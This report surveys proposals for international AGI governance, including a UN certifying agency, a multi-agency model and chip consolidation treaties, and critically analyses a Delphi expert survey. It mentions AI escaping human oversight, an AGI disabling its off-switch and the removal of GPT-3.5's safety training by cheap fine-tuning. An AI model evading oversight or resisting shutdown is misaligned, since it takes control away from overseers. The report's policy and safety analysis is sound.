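# International governance models for artificial general intelligence: a UN agency, shared responsibility and treaty control of AI chips

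## Why international control of AGI is proposed, and the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people or better. Under proposals for its international governance, states would jointly decide who may build such systems, under what conditions, and how to detect violations. In the best-known proposal, from spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to govern work on superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Alternatives proposed since then include a UN agency that would certify national licensing and a treaty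 that would gather the most powerful AI chips into supervised computing centres.

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, in a paper that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, places in the field of international security. He meant systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Later definitions dropped the military setting and differ widely in what they require. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*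 (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, requires much more of AGI, which must do essentially every economically useful task that people do, more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system could beat most office workers at most of their jobs and still fall short of this definition for years because some specialists remained better or cheaper.

Even a single test can support more than one threshold for AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing each AI system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A treaty could require a system to score above the sample's median, or at its 99th percentile, in all ten faculties to count as AGI. Scores also depend on how a test is run. The AGI Society's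 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that come without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

Astra, released in September 2026, also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous mathematical question, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. OpenAI said a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said much the same, but neither gave a definition or a test. Later that month, Musser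 observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft illustrates the difficulty of writing AGI into a legal text, because some of its terms depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report that the contract's definition of AGI included a requirement that the systems be able to generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors. In February 2026 the two companies affirmed that the definition stood. In April Microsoft announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took as the end of the AGI clause. Rival states could not count on agreeing to drop a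 troublesome term, as business partners can, and a government accused of building AGI would cite whichever definition cleared it.

Treaty drafters have handled this problem in different ways. Forethought's draft keeps its demanding definition and lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when a system has met it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its legal definition is an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so under the draft, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's numerical limits counts as an attempt to build ASI. Inspectors then have to measure the computing that goes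 into a system, which they can do before anyone knows how capable it will be.

Generality and level of intelligence are separate, although people often use AGI and ASI interchangeably. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a slide presentation for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, describes a path from AGI to ASI. In it, early AGI equals people across diverse tasks, a middle stage rewrites its own code to improve itself, and late AGI becomes an ASI beyond human control. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with ASI, but because of self-improvement they want to halt development before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research.

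### Shared dangers and the race

A country can regulate its own laboratories well and still be harmed by AI built elsewhere. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people can use AI products from across a border, and that the effects of accidents and attacks also cross borders. They conclude that national rules may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts them. Glenn's slides list such risks from the Council's report on AGI: cyberattacks on energy grids and financial systems, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and AI that irreversibly escapes human oversight.

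Governments might each prefer that everyone slow down, yet prefer racing to being the only one that stops, because competition puts whoever stops first at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The first is that a rival may develop superintelligence before the other country does. The second is that fear of this may lead to war, since a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to strike early. The third is that hurried developers may neglect safety until people lose control of the systems, in which case neither country wins.

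In late 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but the rest of the world remained free to continue, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are based on the gaps between existing models. They don't show how near the danger is, because Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many years separate today's best models from ASI.

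The race argument's strength depends on how much winning matters and whether both sides are racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to take both unilateral and cooperative safety measures, and to avoid provoking the race it fears. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from attacks that a superintelligence might devise, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If those sceptics are right, coming second matters less and countries have less reason to race. The cross-border harms would remain, since a terrorist group with a capable model could do damage without any superpower rivalry.

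Some supporters of international control have other reasons for it. Ho and colleagues also want poorer countries to gain access to advanced systems, and developers to face consistent rules. Forethought gives great weight to keeping any single country from controlling superintelligence and, through it, the world. These motives lead to different designs, and both kinds have drawbacks. A regime meant to prevent extinction tries to stop the technology, while one meant to prevent domination may build it and divide the controls. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

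### Why so many proposals turn to chips

AI is harder for inspectors to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues note, and the available measures of its capabilities are imprecise. The hardware is easier to find than models, datasets or algorithms. Finished models and datasets are files that anyone with access can copy, and an algorithm may be only an idea in a researcher's head.

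Developers create or improve a model by training it, which means using computers to adjust its parameters (up to trillions of them) until its outputs get better. Training includes the first long run on huge datasets and later refinement. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The same chips can do both, so a building full of them may be serving customers or training a more powerful model.

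The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations, that it uses. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. A chip's capacity is measured in FLOP per second. Their draft counts capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 990 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. One H100 at full speed would need about 128 years to do the computing behind DeepSeek-R1. At half speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when estimating training costs, a thousand H100s would need about three months and ten thousand a little over nine days. This is why proposed controls focus on large clusters more than on hobbyists' machines.

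The H100-equivalent lets inspectors add up a mixed stock of chips from several makers. It leaves out memory bandwidth, which also affects training, though Scher and colleagues judge that bandwidth matters less than operations per second.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why computing power is a better target for governance than data, algorithms or trained models. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a great deal of electricity. Governments can exclude others from it by refusing to export advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, with FLOP as a proxy for capability. Production is concentrated too, with most of the world's AI chips coming from Taiwan. However, an inspector cannot tell from any of this what a given chip is doing. The European Union and, until January 2025, the United States attached legal duties to the amount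 of computing used in training, but both relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

### Treaties, agencies and joint projects

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. It may set precise limits, as arms control treaties do, or it may be a framework convention, which sets aims and general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols or national law. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI in general for signature in September 2024. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international AI treaty, but faults it for supplying values without the institutional mechanisms to put them into practice.

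An international agency is a standing organisation with staff, a budget and a mandate. Its members are usually governments, but they can include other groups. The Millennium Project, the futures research network behind Glenn's presentation, uses the term TransInstitution for a body that governments, companies, academics and civil society groups run jointly. An agency and the rules it applies can come from separate agreements. States approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the START arms treaty in 1991. According to Scher and colleagues, each country settled the details of nuclear inspections with the IAEA, so they do not appear in the NPT.

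A joint project builds AGI. Forethought defines an international AGI project as one that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. It favours a coalition of democracies over a UN-led project, which it considers more legitimate but less feasible.

Reformers can combine these instruments. The Council of Presidents' report recommended an observatory to track AGI research and give early warnings, an international certification system and a framework convention. It also recommended a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency, but not the agency itself.

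Whatever the legal form, somebody has to do the work. Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies could perform, and LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts the proposals into seven models by what the institution would do. For AGI, the designs differ mainly in how they assign six jobs:

- Setting standards means agreeing on what safe development and use require. The International Civil Aviation Organization is a common precedent.
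- Licensing means permitting or refusing particular systems or developers. An international body can issue licences itself or certify that national authorities do so properly.
- Verification covers the means by which parties check that others are keeping the agreement, such as audits, inspections and satellite images.
- Enforcement makes a violation costly, through diplomatic pressure, sanctions or, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, action to disrupt a forbidden project.
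- Sharing benefits means giving countries access to AI and helping them to use it. Ho and colleagues compare this with Gavi, the partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries.
- Building the technology means developing advanced AI under common control, so that members do not have to race each other for it.

A UN AGI agency would set standards, certify how countries license AGI and watch for dangerous developments. The multi-agency model would keep such an agency in the lead but give some functions to existing bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Carnegie's researchers expect something like this to emerge anyway, with several institutions sharing responsibility. Chip consolidation would move the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of declared, supervised computing centres.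 Its main purpose is verification, but it would also share benefits through symmetric access rights, a treaty promise that all parties may use the chips on the same terms. A joint project would build AGI and share its benefits, and in Forethought's version its members would also ban frontier training anywhere else. Decentralised development would give none of the six jobs to a central authority. AGI would emerge from the work of many developers, and no state or company would own it.

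## How an expert survey rated five models

At the end of 2023 the Millennium Project asked an international panel how effective five models for governing AGI would be. Its report *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) ranks a TransInstitution first, followed by a multi-agency model under a UN AGI agency, decentralised development, chip consolidation, and a UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI. Only ten percentage points separate first from last. The ranking counts only favourable ratings, which hides how sharply the panel split over chip consolidation.

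### From 55 AGI leaders to an open panel

The survey was the second phase of a three-phase study. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) covers the first phase, which collected the views of 55 AGI leaders in the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for that phase. The project then drew up 41 possible requirements for AGI governance and the five models, and presented them to a broader panel. In the third phase, five authors wrote scenarios of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035.

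In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Traditionally this happens in rounds, with each questionnaire building on the results of the last, but the project used a Real-Time Delphi, which has no rounds. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants could return to the online questionnaire as often as they liked to read other people's comments and edit their own answers. The report gives only the final ratings, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds or whether the panel moved towards agreement.

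A total of 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. (The report gives the number who answered none as 113, but 338 minus 229 is 109.) Participants could skip questions, and between 179 and 190 people rated each model.

Before rating the models, the panel gave each of the 41 requirements a score out of ten. Three quarters gave a 9 or 10 to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch, and 74% did so for a rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI. Among the aims for a UN agency, 66% gave top scores to the ability to deter AGI arms races. Fewer strongly supported the means, with 38% giving top scores to a power to regulate or intercept the chip sales and electricity of serious repeat offenders, and 28% to learning from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties.

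### The ratings and the split over chips

For each model, panellists chose one of five ratings of effectiveness, from very high to very low, with "50/50" in the middle.

| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution working with narrow AI systems | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 51% | 20% |
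| Multi-agency model led by a UN AGI agency | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 47% | 24% |
| Decentralised emergence of AGI that no one owns | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 45% | 25% |
| Chip consolidation with symmetric access rights | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 42% | 36% |
| UN AI agency with divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41% | 26% |

The shares of high ratings are the published ones, which the project seems to have got by adding rounded percentages. Calculated from the counts, the shares are 50.3% for the TransInstitution and 46.2% for the multi-agency model. Only the TransInstitution had a majority of high ratings, with 90 out of 179. If one of those 90 people had chosen 50/50 instead, no model would have had a majority.

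Chip consolidation came fourth on favourable ratings but drew the most unfavourable ones, 64 out of 180. When unfavourable ratings are subtracted from favourable ones, it comes last with 6 points, behind the TransInstitution (31), the multi-agency model (22), decentralised development (20) and the two-division agency (15).

Chip consolidation and the two-division agency are one point apart in the published ranking, but the panel reacted to them differently. A third of those who rated the two-division agency chose 50/50, the highest share for any model, while chip consolidation had the lowest, at 23%. Most panellists took a side on moving the chips, and many thought it would fail. Their doubts matter because the plan depends on the cooperation of whoever owns the chips, though the panellists were not speaking for those owners.

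Even a random sample of 180 people would leave considerable uncertainty. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 180), or about 7 percentage points either way. If separate samples had rated two models, the margin for the gap between them would be about 10 points. The gap between first and last place, calculated from the exact counts, is 9 points. The true margin could be narrower because the panels for the five questions overlapped heavily, but calculating it would require each person's answers, and the report gives only totals. The difference in low ratings between chip consolidation and the TransInstitution is 16 points, which exceeds even the 10-point margin.

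Panellists rated each model separately and could favour more than one, for example both a TransInstitution and a chip treaty. The percentages are therefore not shares of a vote. Of the 920 ratings, 412 were high or very high, an average of slightly more than two of the five models per panellist.

### Who answered

The sample was not random, which is a bigger problem than the margin of error. The project recruited through its local branches around the world, called Nodes, and through its other contacts. It also posted an open invitation, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), which gave the access code to anyone studying or working on the subject. Nobody can say what share of the people invited took part, or how they differed from those who did not.

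Other expert surveys do report how many people they invited and how many took part. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which asked what AGI laboratories should do, received 51 responses from 92 invitations. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study on European AI policy, invited 203 experts and ended up with 29, a poor response that readers can at least see.

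The Millennium Project deliberately included more than AI researchers in its panel, arguing that trusted global governance would also need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. This is reasonable for a question about institutions, since a specialist in neural networks may know little about how the WTO works. But the report breaks the panel down only by region and gender, so readers can't check whether the lawyers and the AI researchers agreed.

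The listed participants range from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, to two science fiction writers, and many came from futures institutes and consultancies. Four worked at the Finland Futures Research Centre and five at the Spanish firm LKS or its offshoot LKS Next. No one on the list gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer, but participants could ask to be left off it. Six people, including the Millennium Project's leader, Jerome Glenn, gave the project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation. If all six rated the models, they could have decided the order of second and third place, or of fourth and fifth.

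Europe supplied 39% of the participants, North America 22%, Latin America 19%, Asia 17% and Africa 3%. These percentages fit a total of 306 people, so they probably include many who signed in but rated nothing. The named participants include 17 based in China, more than in many Western surveys, but only two in India and four in all of Africa. Among those who stated their gender, 76% were men. This panel is weak evidence of how the countries with the fewest chips would view a promise of equal access to them.

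### What the panel was rating

The survey described each model to the panel in a single sentence, and some sentences combined several proposals. The question on chip consolidation covered both training and inference chips, so someone who wanted to supervise training but not inference had to give the two a single rating. The description of the TransInstitution also included a system of narrow AIs that would carry out governance tasks and report to people, so its first place could reflect enthusiasm for the body, the software or both.

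The questions also did not specify whether an effective model was one that prevented extinction, prevented domination by one country or shared the benefits. The invitation and the report defined AGI slightly differently. The invitation defined it as AI that finds novel strategies for novel problems at or beyond human level, while the report's definition adds the ability to edit its own code and act autonomously.

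Panellists were not asked whether governments would accept a model. Some considered feasibility anyway, at least when scoring the requirements. One gave a 7 to governance software inside every AGI because it seemed unrealistic. Another admitted giving a 10 to a proposal to watch for signs of emerging superintelligence mostly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. In several comments on decentralised development, panellists predicted that it would happen whatever governments did. People who reasoned this way may have given it a high rating because they thought it likely, not because they endorsed it.

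The choice of models also limits the results. The panel did not rate a joint AGI project, a halt to development or national regulation without any global body, so there is no baseline for judging the 51%. It also did not rate the simplest UN agency, one that only certifies national licensing. Four of the questions about requirements asked what such an agency should include, assuming one would exist, and covered only nonmilitary AGI. The Delphi's five models also do not correspond neatly to the seven in LawAI's review.

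For these reasons, the survey is more useful for its objections and design ideas than for its ranking of the models. Among the numerical results, only the unusually strong opposition to chip consolidation deserves some weight, and it describes this panel, not experts in general.

### Later publications and newer surveys

The Millennium Project (2024) announced in July of that year that it had first drafts of the five scenarios. In August 2025, De Gruyter published the first two phases of the study as a book, Glenn's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to Glenn's article for the Club of Rome, *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the book also includes answers from the AI model Claude to the 22 questions, for comparison. Because of the study, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked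 Glenn to chair its panel on AGI.

The Millennium Project (2026) released all three phases in August as a 169-page report, *Future AI–AGI*. Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, Jose Cordeiro and Glenn wrote the scenarios, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a web page with the same title as the book. The scenarios explore how governance might unfold, from failure to success, but they do not test the panel's ratings, which date from 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model.

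Later accounts make the survey sound larger and more conclusive than it was. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people from 65 countries, but only 229 of them answered any questions, and fewer than 200 rated each model. The 2025 book mentions a panel from 47 countries, perhaps because it leaves out people who only signed in. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports that the study rated a hybrid system of people and AI "the most likely" to keep AI development in line with human rights and well-being. The panel had rated the system's effectiveness, and the question did not mention human rights or well-being.

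Glenn also campaigns for one of the options, an international AGI agency. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn urges the audience to write to their presidents and foreign ministers in support of a UN session leading to such an agency. This is a reason to read the project's summaries with care, but the published ranking does not obviously favour the agency, since the TransInstitution ranked above both UN models.

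No newer survey appears to have compared these models or a similar set. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous Delphi survey, with three rounds, 272 experts and public data. The experts judged AI developers and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of risk, but they did not rate international institutions against each other.

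The closest recent equivalent is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% expected international AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than coherent. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also asked what would most likely have led to a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by then. The most common answer was an agreement between the United States and China, though a UN-led process was also an option. These answers are forecasts, so an expert who thinks a UN agency is the best model could still expect a US-China agreement. The panel was also much less geographically diverse than the Millennium Project's, with 84% of those who gave a location based in North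 America.

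## A UN agency that certifies national licensing

The simplest UN agency under discussion would certify that governments had sound procedures for licensing AGI, but would not issue licenses itself. The Delphi panel rated the parts of this arrangement but not the whole.

### From the developer's audit to the UN certificate

The developer would first have to prove in an audit that its AGI was safe and aligned with recognised values. Auditors would also examine the training material, the off-switch and the software meant to pause the AGI after any unexpected action. The national authority would check computer security and staff vetting, set criteria for when the AGI could act without asking a person, and issue a licence. The UN agency would certify the national procedure. Once the AGI was in use, its users would keep a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, software inside the AGI would report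 continuously to the authorities, and authorised third parties would make unscheduled inspections to check whether the developer still met the licence terms.

The Millennium Project sometimes describes the UN as certifying a country's licensing procedures and sometimes as certifying individual licences. If the UN certified procedures, its staff would review each national authority periodically and might never see a particular AGI. If it certified licences, it would have to judge every system, making it a second licensing authority.

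Certifying procedures is cheaper and easier for governments to accept, but it leaves the decision with officials who may want their own country's AGI to win a race. A lenient authority could pass if its paperwork was in order. One remedy in the survey was to give the UN random access to AGI code, which 40% of the panel scored 9 or 10 out of 10. A panellist expected some countries to refuse, and suggested giving the access to national agencies that would report to the UN. This would still leave the UN relying on the same national officials.

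The panel scored the features in several separate lists. In the first, 70% gave a 9 or 10 to a way to turn off an AGI, both manually and automatically, if it broke its operating rules, and 57% gave those scores to compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI. Only 39% gave top scores to national licensing procedures, which the rest of this design depends on. In other lists, 57% strongly supported prior proof of safety and 47% supported unscheduled inspections.

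### Requirements that may be impossible to meet

Forty-nine per cent of the panel strongly supported auditing the training material to avoid biases and instil shared human values. One panellist objected that datasets may run to trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion English words, which would take one person about 5,700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Software could search the text for known dangers, such as instructions for making weapons, but it could not settle which biases are harmful or whose values to instil. Panellists pointed out that cultures disagree about both.

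Support was weaker for putting software inside every AGI, either to audit it continuously (29%) or to apply UN rules that the agency would update like an antivirus program (33%). A developer who controls the AGI's files and the computers running it could remove or bypass such software, so it would mainly restrain developers who already meant to comply. A UN update channel into every certified AGI would also be an attractive target for hackers.

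An off-switch is easier to provide, at least while the AGI runs in its developer's own data centres. A switch there can't stop copies that other people run elsewhere. Panellists worried about how a shutdown would affect hospitals and other services that had come to rely on the AGI, and about attackers or careless operators triggering the switch. One suggested shutting down the AGI's modules separately.

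Users can already download many models and alter them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this through OpenAI's own service, so users can sometimes alter a model even when its files are private. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but any licensing law would have to specify whether an altered AGI needs a new licence. Requiring one could leave the authority with a very large number of minor variants to review, but without that requirement the audit may describe a system that nobody uses any more.

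Proof of safety is the most doubtful requirement. One panellist called "safety" too vague and suggested starting with red lines, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and demanding formal proof that the AGI would not cross them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a less demanding test, in which a developer might submit a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and nuclear plant operators already have to make similar ones. An authority could issue licences on the basis of such cases, but two honest authorities might judge the same case differently, and the UN would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

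### What advisers to the UN recommended

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. The body's 39 members, from 33 countries, did not know whether boundless benefits or disaster was more likely, and confined themselves to near-term opportunities and risks. They also cited the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. Instead they proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and four other measures, with a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate them.

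This was a judgement about timing, since the members accepted that AI might need an institution with more authority, including powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more acute. Their executive summary gives no test for when the risks are acute enough, so governments can cite it both for and against an agency.

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) took up AGI because earlier UN work had focused on narrower AI. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, who can advise it but not direct it. In 2024 the Council called for an expert panel, which Glenn chaired. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel's nine members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue.

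The panel's report came out in May 2025 in several languages. The Dutch version is UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), and *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on the blog dw2 (2025), reproduces the main passages in English. The panel asked for a General Assembly session on AGI to consider its four recommendations. They include an observatory of AGI research that would draw on the UN's new scientific panel, a framework convention, and a feasibility study, preferably a fast one, for a UN AGI agency. The convention would set red lines for development and sort AGI into tiers of risk, with responses ranging from standards and licensing to joint research facilities for the riskier systems.

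The panel gave almost no detail about its remaining recommendation, an international certification system. It only repeated an earlier sentence from its report about the need for robust governance, and named no certifier, standard or test. Glenn has since said that certification should cover alignment with human values, controlled and non-deceptive behaviour, and secure development, but not how anyone would verify these. The panel also wrote that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing AGI's gravest risks with high confidence. If that is still true, an auditor who required proof of safety would have to refuse every licence, and licensing would amount to a ban.

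UNCPGA's conclusion includes a dedicated AGI agency in the panel's approach, although the panel had recommended only a feasibility study. In May 2026 Glenn still listed the special session and a resolution to start the study as matters for discussion. Glenn also listed a proposal that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, help write model laws for licensing AGI. Until some countries pass such laws, a UN agency would have no licensing procedures to certify.

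### Three legal routes

The General Assembly could create an AGI body by resolution, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, because Article 22 of the UN Charter lets it set up subsidiary organs. It used a resolution in August 2025 to establish the scientific panel and the policy dialogue (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). But outside internal matters such as the UN's budget, Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations. So such a body could publish standards and certify countries that volunteered, but it could not oblige a government to license AGI or admit inspectors.

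A specialised agency, such as the ITU or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), has its own founding treaty and a separate agreement that links it to the UN. Its members must do what the treaty requires, but that may be less than it appears. For example, a country that cannot follow an ICAO standard may notify the organisation of the difference instead. The letter that Mindplex describes, which asked for a special session on AGI, favours this route and calls for a group of willing states to draft a UN convention on AI that could lead to a specialised agency.

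States could also set up the agency through a separate treaty, as they did with the IAEA. The IAEA reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council but is not a specialised agency. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty-based institution under UN auspices. Members' duties depend more on what the treaty requires than on whether the body is a specialised agency. Either kind of treaty could give inspectors the right to enter data centres, but only in countries that ratified it. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

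### The IAEA as a template

As Lawfare notes, the IAEA is unusual among international organisations because monitoring and verification are an important part of its work. Its General Conference includes all member states, a 35-member Board of Governors takes many of the main decisions, and a Director General heads the staff. Article II of its Statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

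The IAEA can inspect a member country's whole nuclear industry only if the country has also concluded a safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of parties without nuclear weapons. The country then keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. For plutonium, the agency's benchmark is 8 kilograms, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. If inspectors find a violation, the matter goes to the agency's Board, which can report it to the Security Council.

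National licensing certified by a UN agency is closely parallel to the system in which international inspectors check national accounts of nuclear material. But nuclear inspectors also measure the material itself. In a 2023 passage quoted by TIME, OpenAI's leaders called for a similar authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment. An agency that only certified procedures would be much weaker than either the nuclear inspectors or the authority OpenAI's leaders proposed.

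Critics doubt that even a strong version would work for AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejects the comparison, though it credits the IAEA's safeguards with extraordinary success, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible software by pointing to the hardware needed to train it. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of nuclear equipment under export control, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. Critics also see less agreement on AI's dangers than there was on nuclear dangers in 1957, and Belfield replies that government testing of new models will supply the evidence.

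The reply about training holds as long as dangerous systems need enormous training runs, as Belfield explicitly assumes, but it helps little after training ends. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the theft would not leave a gap in the accounts as stolen plutonium does. AI also has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium, because the computing used in training is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a system is.

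The IAEA can help a country to build power stations without giving it a bomb, whereas an AGI that designs medicines might also help to design weapons. It would be safer for an AGI agency to share supervised access to such a system than to share the system itself. The NPT also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of everyone else, and they accept safeguards only voluntarily. An AGI treaty with the same exemption would exclude the countries closest to building AGI, which most need inspecting.

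### Chips as an incentive, and the certification of whole countries

Belfield proposes four institutions that build on one another. Under national rules, developers would notify their government before training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, protect their models from theft, report on the use of large data centres and submit to safety tests before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise these rules, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project.

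Access to chips would give countries a reason to accept oversight, which a UN certificate alone does not provide. Chips improve so quickly that a country could not rely on a stockpile. Belfield thinks only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively in the agreement. A state that complied again could regain access. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, divide the world into haves and have-nots as the NPT did, and possibly antagonise China.

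The threat works best against importers with few alternatives. The United States would lose its chips only if Taiwan and other allies enforced the agreement against their main protector. Belfield also considers an agency of US allies more likely than one that includes China, because of general rivalry, Chinese objections to American export controls, and fears of espionage. Such an agency might work among its members, but it would not be a UN agency and could not reassure the United States and China about each other. One of its foundations has also weakened since Belfield wrote, because the US federal requirement to report large training runs has ended.

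A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues is closer to the Delphi's. Their International AI Organisation would certify jurisdictions, meaning whole countries or other territories with their own laws. Belfield's agency would instead monitor particular firms and computing clusters, and might inspect them itself, though Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum. Models for certifying jurisdictions include ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

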